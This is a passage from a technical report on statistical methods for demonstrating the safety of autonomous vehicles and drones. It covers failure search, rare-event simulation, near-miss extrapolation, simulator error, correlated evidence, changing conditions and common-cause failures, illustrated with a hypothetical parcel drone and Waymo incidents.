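Warner and colleagues searched for failures in the truck's planning software. In their scenario, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane while errors in the simulated sensors shift its apparent position. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose errors that cause a collision, with higher rewards for more likely errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30% of error patterns and trains a generative model to produce more like them.

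| Method | Runs after training | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% of runs |

The search methods were designed to select harmful sensor errors, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 ordinary runs produced no collisions, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate under the assumed error model. That model is pessimistic, since Warner and colleagues chose errors at the limit of what the sensor specification allows.

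In four of the nine collisions that the diffusion method found, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Adaptive stress testing found collisions with much less computation, but those collisions tended to follow a single pattern and required less likely sensor errors. A developer who fixed only that pattern might leave the more likely failures in place.

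Engineers can also use a search for failures to estimate their probability, as long as they can calculate the weights. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose disturbances step by step, based on the state of the system. They weight every run by how likely its disturbances would have been in normal use. On four test systems, this gave more accurate failure probabilities than ordinary simulation and other importance sampling methods. Good estimates are hard to get from long simulations, because the variance of the weighted estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs.

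### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. For the drone, these could be position losses that last longer and longer, up to the 30-second deadline. The probability of failure is then a product:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

The engineers begin with ordinary runs and set the first level so that about a tenth of them reach it. They make small random changes to those runs, keep the changed versions that still reach the level, and set the next level so that a tenth of these pass it. Six levels reach a probability of one in a million. The number of runs needed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/P instead of with 1/P, as *SCARCE* (2026) explains. If the runs were independent, a 10% standard error would take about 32,000 runs in total across the six levels, compared with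 100 million ordinary runs. In practice it takes more than 32,000, because each changed run resembles the one it came from.

The method needs a measure that gets steadily worse before a failure. If a power fault turned off the drone's navigation and landing camera together, the drone might go from normal flight to an unrecovered loss with no intermediate levels. When a system can fail in several separate regions, the runs may also all stay near one of them and give an inaccurate probability, as Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. They propose choosing the levels so that runs continue in several directions. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in the driverless-car industry, practitioners already use similar methods but find them limited by the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

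| Method | Estimates a probability? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | Yes | Needs about 100/p runs for a 10% standard error |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Can miss failures outside the targeted region |
| Subset simulation | Yes | Can get stuck near one kind of failure |
| Adaptive stress testing, diffusion-based sampling | No, unless engineers reweight the runs and cover all failures | Can find many versions of the same failure |

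### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and engineers can record them on real roads as well as in simulation. They can then estimate the crash rate from these near misses using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. They choose a measure of closeness, such as the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. They keep only the events closer than a set threshold, fit a curve to them, and extend the curve to the point of contact.

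Suppose that the drone came within 5 metres of a building 100 times in its 100,000 flight hours but never hit one. The usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, gives the chance that such a near miss ends in contact as

(1 + 5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the curve, and ξ sets how quickly its tail shrinks. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−5/σ). If the bracket is zero or negative, the chance is zero. With σ fixed at 1 metre, the answer depends almost entirely on ξ.

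| ξ | Chance that a near miss ends in contact | Collisions per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so all of these rows would be consistent with the data if the best estimate were zero. An interval for the collision rate must account for this uncertainty.

The choice of closeness measure and threshold also matters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies by Åsljung and colleagues, whose estimates from ordinary driving agreed with crash statistics and needed much less driving than a conventional test. But the accuracy depended heavily on how they measured closeness. The measure has to suit the type of crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*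 (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) notes that the simple time to collision works for vehicles following one another but not for crossing paths. An arbitrary threshold can also bias the result, so *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) estimates the threshold from the data along with the curve.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the approach against police records. They simulated human-driven traffic at five junctions in Leeds for five hours each, once with a traditional rule-based model and once with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They extrapolated from the simulated near misses to crashes per year and checked whether each prediction fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate.

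| Source of the prediction | Junctions within the interval |
|---|---|
| Near misses, learned model, each hour analysed separately | 5 of 5 |
| Near misses, learned model, all hours pooled | 3 of 5 |
| Near misses, rule-based model | 0 of 5 |
| Simulated crashes, learned model | 0 of 5 |

Counting the simulated crashes directly gave zero at three junctions and 47,304 crashes a year at a junction where the actual figure was below three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many near misses in training but few or no crashes. The rule-based model used its default settings, and it has done better in earlier studies that first calibrated it to the junction.

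The result is promising for near misses, but five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. At two of the junctions, the interval for the real rate ran from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so very different predictions would have passed. At one of these two junctions, the same simulated traffic gave 1.79 crashes a year when the researchers analysed each hour separately and 0.01 when they pooled the hours. An assurance case that relied on such an estimate would have to report both figures.

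Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) objects that extrapolation relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to check, and that many close encounters end safely. A drone whose motor suddenly seized could hit a building even if it had never come close to one before.

### Allowing for errors in the simulator

A failure rate estimated in simulation applies to the simulated drone, and the real drone may behave differently. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish between false confidence, when a simulator fails to reproduce real failures, and false alarms, when it produces failures that would not happen in reality. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported on more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics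 and safety outcomes. A simulator can produce realistic camera images and still model braking poorly. According to UN News, the new UN rules for driverless vehicles require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria.

Running the same test in several simulators can reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) accepts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three simulators. This spares developers from investigating failures caused by simulator bugs, but the rule would be dangerous for estimating an upper bound on the failure probability, because it would exclude a failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduced. Using several simulators also cannot reveal a hazard that all of them omit.

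Engineers can include the simulator's error in the interval if they are willing to assume a limit on it. Suppose the drone's probability of 0.0001 for the dangerous region comes from ten hours in that region out of 100,000 logged flight hours, and the engineers believe the simulated failure rate is within a factor of two of the real one.

| Uncertainty included | Contribution of the region, failures per million hours |
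|---|---|
| Chance variation in the 1,000 runs | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| Also how often the conditions occur | 1.8 to 12 |
| Also a simulator error of up to a factor of two | 0.9 to 24 |

The limit is 10 per million, so the simulation no longer shows that even this one region is acceptable. More runs would barely help, because they would narrow only the uncertainty in the first row. Unlike the other numbers, the factor of two is a judgement, and the final interval is valid only if that judgement is right.

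Real tests can check the judgement to some extent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails the accuracy test and has to be improved. However, the exact confidence interval for the road rate alone is about 2% to 5.4%, so the difference could also be due to chance. Even perfect agreement on a near-miss rate of 3% would not show whether the simulator is accurate for failures that happen once in 100,000 hours.

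Other methods pair individual real and simulated tests. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a robot arm through the same task in reality and in simulation. They average the results of many simulated trials, then correct that average by the mean difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs. In their experiments, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. The reduction can be larger when the simulator is very accurate. In *Sim2Val* (2025), 138 pairs of real and simulated driving scenes gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes alone. But that interval was for how close a car came to other road users at junctions, which can be measured in every scene, whereas almost no scene contains a rare failure.

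The 60 recovery tests show why pairing helps so little with rare failures. Suppose the engineers repeated each test in simulation and the drone passed every time there too. The average correction would be zero, but the drone might still have a fault that the simulator never reproduces. The upper bound on how often that fault makes a recovery fail would still be 4.9%.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators and real trials to compute a confidence interval for a system's failure rate, and the interval is valid however bad the simulators are. For each possible failure rate, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before every real trial. A collection of simulators determines the size of the bet, but only the real outcome determines whether it wins. Once the money reaches 20 units, the method rules out that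 rate with 95% confidence. Engineers can check the resulting interval after every trial without increasing the risk of error. In the paper's experiments, the interval was about 52% narrower on average than intervals from existing methods.

When no trial fails, however, even perfect simulators cannot make the upper bound lower than the ordinary binomial bound. After a successful trial, a bet against a failure rate μ can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − μ). To reach 20 units in 60 successful trials, μ must be at least 4.9%, which equals the binomial bound.

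The drone's makers can therefore do nearly as much real testing as before and get a bound that holds however inaccurate the simulator is, or they can get a tighter bound that depends on the simulator being accurate. DNV argues that evidence based on assumptions is still valuable if those assumptions are explicit enough for others to challenge. The makers could also forbid flights near tall buildings in strong gusts. Those conditions would then be outside the operating domain, so the claim would no longer depend on how well the simulator reproduces them.

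## Checking whether past evidence applies to future operation

The drone's 100,000 hours without an unrecovered loss of position put the 95% upper bound on its loss rate at 0.00003 per hour. The formula would give the same bound if the drone had flown all those hours on calm, clear mornings, or if the next update replaced its navigation software. Such a bound accounts only for the error from a limited sample, and only if the statistical model behind it is right. The makers therefore have to check separately whether flight outcomes are independent, whether conditions and software will stay the same, and whether future flights will bring new kinds of trouble.

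### One cause, many vehicles

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars can cross a junction with dead lights but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo's cars in the city's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

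When one cause can stop many vehicles, their hours of operation no longer count as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 20 parcel drones fly at the same time, so that their 100,000 flight hours take only 5,000 hours on the clock. If every serious fault in the satellite signals would disable all 20, the makers have really observed 5,000 independent hours. The upper bound is then 3/5,000, or 0.0006 per hour, which is 20 times the original figure. More generally,

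effective exposure = exposure / average number of failures per cause

If a typical cause would disable five drones, the 100,000 hours are worth 20,000, and the bound is 0.00015. Statisticians use a similar correction for outcomes that come in groups. With n outcomes in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between any two outcomes in a group, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.2, 100,000 hours shrink to about 21,000.

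The makers can check for clustering by looking at when and where the four losses of position happened. If the flying was spread evenly over 250 days, four independent losses would have only a 2.4% chance of including two on the same day, so a shared date would suggest a shared cause. Four losses can reveal only strong clustering, so brief signal dropouts, which are much more common, give a better test. If the dropouts cluster, the makers can count causes instead of failures and use the smaller exposure. They could also add a second navigation method that doesn't need satellites, which would remove the shared cause.

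### A small doubt about independence

An assessor may believe that outcomes are independent without being certain. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao add this doubt to conservative Bayesian inference. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

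(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is higher, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. If λ is 1, the first result determines all the others, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however many tests there are. A system whose chance of failing a test is slightly above 1 in 10,000 could then have an almost 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

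Salako and Zhao considered assessors who gave 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence that x was below 0.0001 rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. Only the doubt about positive correlation had a noticeable effect.

Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests of a system that probably has some fault. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 0.000047. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

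The same method applies to the drone if each flight hour counts as a test. Before the flights, the assessor was 90% sure that the rate was at most 5 per million hours.

| Initial belief in positive correlation | Worst-case confidence in the limit after 100,000 clean hours | Highest confidence that clean hours can ever give | Confidence after a million clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | Approaches 100% | 99.9% |
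| 0.1% | 93.6% | 97.8%, at 460,000 hours | 86% |
| 1% | 92.7% | 93.8%, at 220,000 hours | 38% |
| 5% | 88.9% | 90%, before any flights | 11% |

A 1% doubt hardly changes the result at 100,000 hours, but it prevents the makers from ever reaching the 95% confidence they need. Confidence eventually falls because a million hours without an unrecovered loss would be surprising even for a good drone. At 5 unrecovered losses per million hours, the chance of such a record is 0.7%, whereas a bad drone with perfectly correlated outcomes would produce it almost every time.

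Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption that few engineers would believe for flights on many routes over many months. But it also represents some ordinary mistakes, such as choosing flights that were too easy or using a recorder that missed failures. The makers can check for the first by comparing the logged conditions with those on future routes, and for the second by feeding known position errors into the recorder to see whether it logs them. Salako and Zhao likewise advise assessors to find evidence against the pessimistic explanations instead of simply running more tests.

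An isolated failure can also help, since a failure followed by successes rules out perfect correlation. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, confidence in a system with a few failures ends up higher than in one with none, but only after much more operation without failure. A system simple enough to have no faults, unlike the drone, also avoids the collapse in confidence. If an assessor is 70% sure that a reactor's shutdown software is faultless and assigns a 1% probability to positive correlation, worst-case confidence levels off at about 98.6%.

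### When the conditions change

Suppose that the drone's true rate of unrecovered losses is 0.000001 per hour in clear air and 0.0001 in fog. If 1% of its hours are foggy, the average is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000002

which is a fifth of the limit. If the operator opens a route along the coast and fog rises to 10% of hours, the average becomes 0.000011 and the drone breaks its limit. Nothing about the drone has changed. The average passes the limit when fog reaches about 9% of hours.

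The makers could not have foreseen the danger from the clean record, because the drone had an 82% chance of flying 100,000 hours in the original mix of conditions without an unrecovered loss. Only 1,000 of those hours were in fog, so by the rule of three the rate of such losses in fog could be as high as 0.003 per hour.

If the makers know the past and future mix of conditions, they can adjust the bound. They divide each condition's future share of the hours by its past share and multiply the old bound by the largest result. Fog goes from 1% to 10% of the hours, so the bound rises tenfold, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. This allows for the worst case, in which all the remaining risk is in fog. Another 9,000 failure-free hours in fog would bring the bound back to 0.00003, but 9,000 more in clear air would not lower it.

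The operator can also exclude fog from the operating domain. Waymo did something similar with storms in November 2026. On 18 November it paused its San Francisco service, but only after several cars had got stuck in flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Banning drone flights in fog would replace a claim about flying in fog with a claim that the operator can predict it, or that the drone can land safely when fog arrives unexpectedly.

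### One pooled rate or several

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism of using a single rate. A pooled model has one accident rate, which the assessor updates with the total miles and total accidents. Popov's multivariate model has a separate rate for each operating condition and also treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. Its overall rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by each condition's share of the miles.

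In one invented example, a car drives in five conditions. The worst has an expected accident rate of 0.0066 per mile and makes up 10% of the expected driving. Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. The expected rate falls in every condition, to 0.0047 in the worst one. But the cars have spent more time than expected in that condition, so its estimated share of driving rises to 22.8%. This change in the mix outweighs the lower rates in each condition, and the expected overall rate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.00245. If the mix had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to about 0.00195.

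| Basis | Confidence that the rate is at most 0.002 | Confidence that it is at most 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before the 500 miles | 41% | 82% |
| Pooled model | 56% | 91% |
| Conservative Bayesian inference with a pooled rate | 54% | 93% |
| Multivariate model | 36% | 76% |

The table illustrates Popov's objection that pooled models, including conservative ones, can be too optimistic. He also finds the conservative method too sensitive to failures. With two accidents in the 500 miles, confidence in a rate of at most 0.002 drops to 0.003% under the conservative method but is still 34% under the multivariate model.

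The example shows that the mix can matter, but the size of the effect depends on Popov's setup. The prior for the mix carries only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so 500 new miles easily outweigh it. His method also assumes that the test miles are representative of future driving. Two of the five cars spent 45 of their 100 miles in the worst condition. If a test manager had sent them there to look for faults, the makers should use those miles to update the accident rate but not the mix.

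There is also a good case for the simpler pooled model. Popov accepts that a pooled rate may be adequate for a large fleet whose average use stays stable, and he notes that engineers routinely assume a fixed pattern of use for nuclear plants and railways. A pooled model needs only one prior, rather than one for each condition, and it doesn't split a small data set further. Popov's model also treats the conditions as unrelated, so accident-free miles in rain don't change the estimate for snow. He concedes that this is a strong assumption, because one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The pooled model makes the opposite assumption, that every mile is equally good evidence about all conditions.

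For the parcel drone, a pooled rate is reasonable as long as the mix of conditions stays close to the mix in the recorded data. The makers should calculate separate rates where they have a physical reason to expect a large difference, as they do with fog. Dividing the data by day of the week would leave less data for each rate with no benefit.

In a keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) called ignoring the mix of conditions "simply a poor practice". He also criticised the growing reliance on difficult test scenarios. Even if a car passes them all, nobody can turn the result into an accident rate without knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road.

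The talk also described a more realistic way to model conditions, in which a car moves between states and stays in each for a random time. One such model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at a junction or on open road, driving fast or slowly, and braking or not. Failures to perceive a hazard affected safety differently from state to state, and failures of the safety monitors had the largest effect. For the drone, this kind of model could represent fog that lasts all morning, so that after one dangerous hour the next is more likely to be dangerous.

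A fleet average can also hide a problem with individual vehicles. A drone at a harbour depot with fog in 15% of its hours would have 16 unrecovered losses per million hours, even if the fleet average stayed at 2. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes that each vehicle combine its own mix of conditions with accident rates from the whole fleet. The maker could then restrict only the vehicles whose operating conditions make the claim false. Popov had to demonstrate this with invented data too, because the American, British and German accident databases he examined lacked enough detail. Few makers can adopt such a method unless they record from the start how much each vehicle operates in each condition.

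### How often a learned component meets each kind of input

The drone's landing camera uses a neural network to recognise power lines. Suppose that it misses them in 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. The overall error rate is 0.15% if 1% of images are foggy, and 0.59% if 10% are. The same network makes errors about four times as often after the move to the coast. An accuracy score from a test set also depends on the mix of images, which often differs from the mix in operation because developers balance their data sets so that rare kinds of image appear as often as common ones.

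Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this weighting on a much finer scale. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate the overall error rate as

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in normal use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. To estimate Opᵢ, they smooth the data from past use into a continuous distribution. To estimate λᵢ, they draw random inputs from the cell and count the errors.

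Both estimates are uncertain, and the method carries this uncertainty through to the result. If the estimates are independent, each cell contributes a variance of

E[λᵢ]² × V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² × V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] × V[Opᵢ]

where E is an expected value and V a variance. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the expected error rate plus 1.645 times the square root of the total variance.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide, because the closest two points of different classes are 0.004013 apart. They assume that all inputs in a cell this small have the same correct label. If later data show two labels in one cell, they count the network as always wrong there.

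Many cells contain no data, and these are the weakest part of the method. Nobody knows the correct label for an empty cell, so Dong and colleagues use whichever label the network itself gives most often to random inputs from it. This works if the network is right more often than not. But if the network consistently mistakes a power line for a branch in some unfamiliar light, the method will record no errors in those cells. Photographs make the problem worse, because the number of cells rises exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues reduce it by compressing each image into a few features before dividing the space into cells.

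The drone's makers could at least report how much of the expected use falls in cells without data. They could also photograph power lines in those conditions and have people label the images, or assume that the system always errs in those cells. That assumption is safe but may give a bound too high to be useful.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The drone's claim applies only to version 3 of its software. The makers could restart the count at zero after every update, but a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a month and updates every month would then never get its upper bound below 0.0003. They would also throw away evidence that has little to do with the software.

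| Evidence from version 3 | Use for version 4 |
|---|---|
| How often fog, gusts and blocked signals occur | Still valid on the same routes and in the same seasons |
| Motor and battery failures | Still valid if the new software does not work them harder |
| Sensor recordings | Engineers can run version 4 on them and compare its position estimates |
| The 60 recovery tests | Engineers should repeat them if the update could affect navigation, landing or anything they share |
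| 100,000 hours without an unrecovered loss | Valid only with an argument that version 4 is no worse |

One easy check is to run version 4 on version 3's sensor recordings, particularly those from the four losses of position. The replay stops being realistic once version 4 would have steered differently, because the recordings contain only what the sensors detected on version 3's path.

The last row matters most for the claim. Salako and Zhao cite conservative methods that Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed for a system that replaces an older one. These methods start from evidence that the new system is no worse than the old. In the simplest version of the argument, the assessor adds up the doubts. Version 4 can miss its limit only if version 3 also misses it or if version 4 is worse than version 3. The assessor's doubt about version 3 is 6.3%. If the assessor also sees a 1% probability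 that version 4 is worse, the total doubt is at most 7.3%, which leaves at least 92.7% confidence that version 4 meets its limit. If that probability is 10%, at least 83.7% confidence remains.

The makers would need a long record of harmless updates to justify the 1%. Twenty in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 14% of updates are harmful, and getting below 1% would take about 300. It would also be hard to tell whether an update had changed a failure rate of only a few per million hours. The confidence therefore has to come mainly from analysing what the update changes. For a new label on the operator's screen, the makers might be able to justify more than 99% confidence that the update is harmless. But 99% would be very hard to defend for a retrained neural network, whose behaviour can change on any image, and the makers should expect to repeat most of the flying.

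### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

All the calculations so far assume that the makers know which conditions matter. To estimate how much they have missed, they can use a method that Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events seen

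This works because comparing a randomly removed event with the rest of the log is like comparing a new event with the whole log. The removed event's kind is missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once. The share of such events therefore indicates how often a new event will be of a kind not in the log.

Suppose that the drones logged 200 disturbances in their 100,000 hours, such as gusts, birds and blocked signals. Twelve kinds occurred once and five occurred twice. The chance that the next disturbance will be new is 12/200, or 6%. An approximate 95% interval, with f₁ for the number of kinds seen once, f₂ for the number seen twice and n for the number of events, is

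f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n

which gives 1.5% to 10.5%. The drones meet 0.002 disturbances per hour, so they should meet a new kind about 0.00012 times per hour, or once in 8,300 hours. That is 12 times the limit for unrecovered losses. If the drone failed to recover from more than one new kind of disturbance in 12, it would break its limit on those alone. At the upper end of the interval, it could afford to fail on only about one in 21.

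The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds. If they treat "pigeon" and "gull" as different, they will find more kinds that occurred once. Before counting, they should choose categories based on whether the drone needs a different response. They can also check the estimate by splitting the log in half. If nine of the last 100 disturbances were of kinds absent from the first 100, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 15% on the chance of a new kind. This bound doesn't rely on the approximation above, and it is conservative because some of the kinds missing from the first half have now been recorded in the second.

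Koopman has argued that driverless cars face a long tail of surprises. Each is extremely rare, but there are so many that together they may account for most of the risk. If so, developers may reduce the risk only slightly by fixing each surprise they encounter.

Two hypothetical fleets each have one surprise per 1,000 hours. In the first, the surprises come from ten kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 hours. In the second, they come from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten million hours. After 100,000 hours, each fleet has had about 100 surprises. The first has almost certainly met all ten kinds, and its developers can fix them all. The second has met about 100 kinds, and if its developers fix every one, 99% of the surprises remain. The Good-Turing estimate is close to zero for the first fleet and about 99% for the second.

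It takes data to determine whether real driving is more like the first fleet or the second, and the answer may differ between a small operating domain and a whole country. Koopman's argument is strongest against the idea that a developer can reach safety by fixing failures one at a time. It doesn't show that the remaining surprises are dangerous, since a cautious vehicle may cope with many situations it has never encountered.

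The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. Popov lists malicious actors and new legislation among the "unknown unknowns" for driverless cars, and neither appears at a steady random rate. If someone starts jamming satellite signals along the drone's routes next year, the makers can't use the log of past disturbances to predict how often it will happen. Experts can also underestimate a hazard they have considered. Popov recalls that the risk assessment for the Fukushima nuclear plant included tsunamis but treated extreme ones as too unlikely to justify a very high seawall. For events like these, the makers need a landing procedure that works even when the drone cannot identify what has gone wrong.

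## Combining failure and recovery estimates for the whole system

For the parcel drone, an unrecovered loss is a loss of position followed by a failed recovery, so its rate is

rate of losses × chance that a recovery fails

The makers have evidence about both parts: four losses in 100,000 flight hours, and 60 recovery tests without a failure. The point estimate is 0.00004 × 0, or zero. For an upper bound, they calculate a 97.5% bound on each part and multiply:

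0.000102 × 0.060 = 0.0000061 unrecovered losses per hour

The product of the two bounds is below the limit of 0.00001, so the drone meets its claim with at least 95% confidence. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, even if the two errors are related. Two ordinary 95% bounds would give a lower product, 0.0000045, but would guarantee only 90% confidence.

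The flights alone gave a bound of 0.00003. Even with a perfect record, 100,000 hours could not have met the limit alone, so the earlier calculation did not give the claim an extra chance to pass by luck. This addresses the concern a reviewer might have that the makers changed methods to get a better answer.

The table shows how the result would change with different evidence.

| Evidence | Bound on losses, per million hours | Bound on failed recoveries | Product, per million hours |
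|---|---|---|---|
| Four losses, 60 successful tests | 102 | 6.0% | 6.1 |
| One of the 60 tests fails | 102 | 8.9% | 9.2 |
| Two of the 60 tests fail | 102 | 11.5% | 11.8 |
| 60 more successful tests | 102 | 3.0% | 3.1 |
| 100,000 more hours with four more losses | 79 | 6.0% | 4.7 |

Another 60 tests would lower the bound more than another 100,000 flight hours, and would cost far less. Smith and Allensworth explain that splitting a rare event into steps generally helps because engineers usually have more data about the steps than about the whole event.

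### What the recovery tests have to represent

The price of this result is an assumption that the staged tests represent real recoveries, although none of them included a power fault that disabled both the navigation receiver and the landing camera. Suppose that a share f of real losses comes from such a fault and that the drone never recovers from it. The bound on failed recoveries becomes

f + (1 − f) × 0.060

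If f is just over 4%, this reaches 9.8% and the drone no longer meets its limit. Four real losses are too few to show that f is below this level. Even if half of all losses came from power faults, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none in four losses. The makers need other evidence, such as a wiring analysis showing that the receiver and the camera have separate power supplies. They could also stage the power fault and see whether the drone lands.

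The mix of tests matters too. Suppose the 60 tests covered four kinds of signal failure, with 15 tests of each. For any one kind, 15 successes only show that recovery fails less than 22% of the time. If most future losses were of that kind, the bound on unrecovered losses could be about twice the limit. The makers should therefore test each kind in roughly the proportion they expect in service, or run enough tests of each to support the claim separately.

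### Two channels with the same unknown weakness

Engineers often add a backup so that one failure does no harm. Suppose that the drone has two identical navigation channels and loses its position only if both fail on the same flight. The engineers do not know whether the channels come from a good batch. They think there is a 10% chance that each channel fails with probability 0.01 per flight, and a 90% chance that the figure is 0.0001. The average is 0.00109, and it is tempting to square it:

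0.00109² = 0.0000012

But both channels come from the same batch, so they are either both good or both bad. The engineers have to square each possible value first and then take the average:

0.1 × 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.0001² = 0.00001

The correct chance of a double failure is more than eight times the first figure. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the error grows with the engineers' uncertainty. With three channels, the same shortcut would give a result too low by a factor of 77.

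The channels in this example do not affect each other, but a failure in one is evidence of a bad batch, raising the probability of one from 10% to 92%. The chance that the other channel also fails is then about 0.9%, rather than 0.1%. A simulation must therefore draw one failure probability for each simulated drone and use it for both channels. Drawing a separate value for each channel would reproduce the mistake.

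Upper bounds avoid this particular error. If the failure probability of each channel is at most 0.01, the chance of a double failure is at most 0.0001, whatever the engineers believe about batches. Similarly, careless assembly could raise both the drone's loss rate and its chance of failing to recover, so multiplying their averages could give too low a result, but the product of their upper bounds would still be a valid upper bound.

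### Common-cause failures

If one event can disable both channels, squaring the failure probability of a single channel underestimates the chance that both fail, even if the single-channel probability is correct. Suppose each channel fails on one flight in 1,000, and 5% of those failures also disable the other channel. Both channels then fail on about one flight in 20,000, compared with one in a million if they failed independently. However reliable the second channel is in other respects, adding it cannot reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 20. Shared causes can also lie outside the machine, as with the San Francisco power cut that stopped many Waymo cars.

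Data on common-cause failures are scarce because most failures affect only one component. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, therefore separate two questions: how often a given component fails, for which there are often plenty of data, and what share of failures involve two, three or more components at once. These shares are called alpha-factors. If s is the number of observations the prior is worth and t is the share expected beforehand, the updated share is

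(number of failures of this size + s × t) / (number of all failures + s)

Troffaes and colleagues illustrate this with a system of four identical components that has failed 36 times. One component failed in 35 of those cases, and two failed in the other. The four have never all failed together, so the estimate for that event depends heavily on the prior. They use a set of priors in which s ranges from 1 to 10. With an s of 10, ten single failures in a row would halve the highest expected share of multiple failures.

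| Method | Share of failures that disable all four components |
|---|---|
| Prior that treats all combinations of shares as equally likely | 2.5% |
| Prior share of 0.5%, worth 10 observations | 0.11% |
| Prior share of 0.5%, worth 1 to 10 observations | 0.014% to 0.11% |
| Data alone, exact 95% upper bound | 8% |

Assessors who agree on the expected share could still get answers that differ eightfold, depending on which prior in the set they use. Like the drone's prior-set intervals, this range covers only expected values. Its upper end is far below 8% because every prior in the set starts from 0.5%. An assessor who cannot defend that figure should not rely on the upper end.

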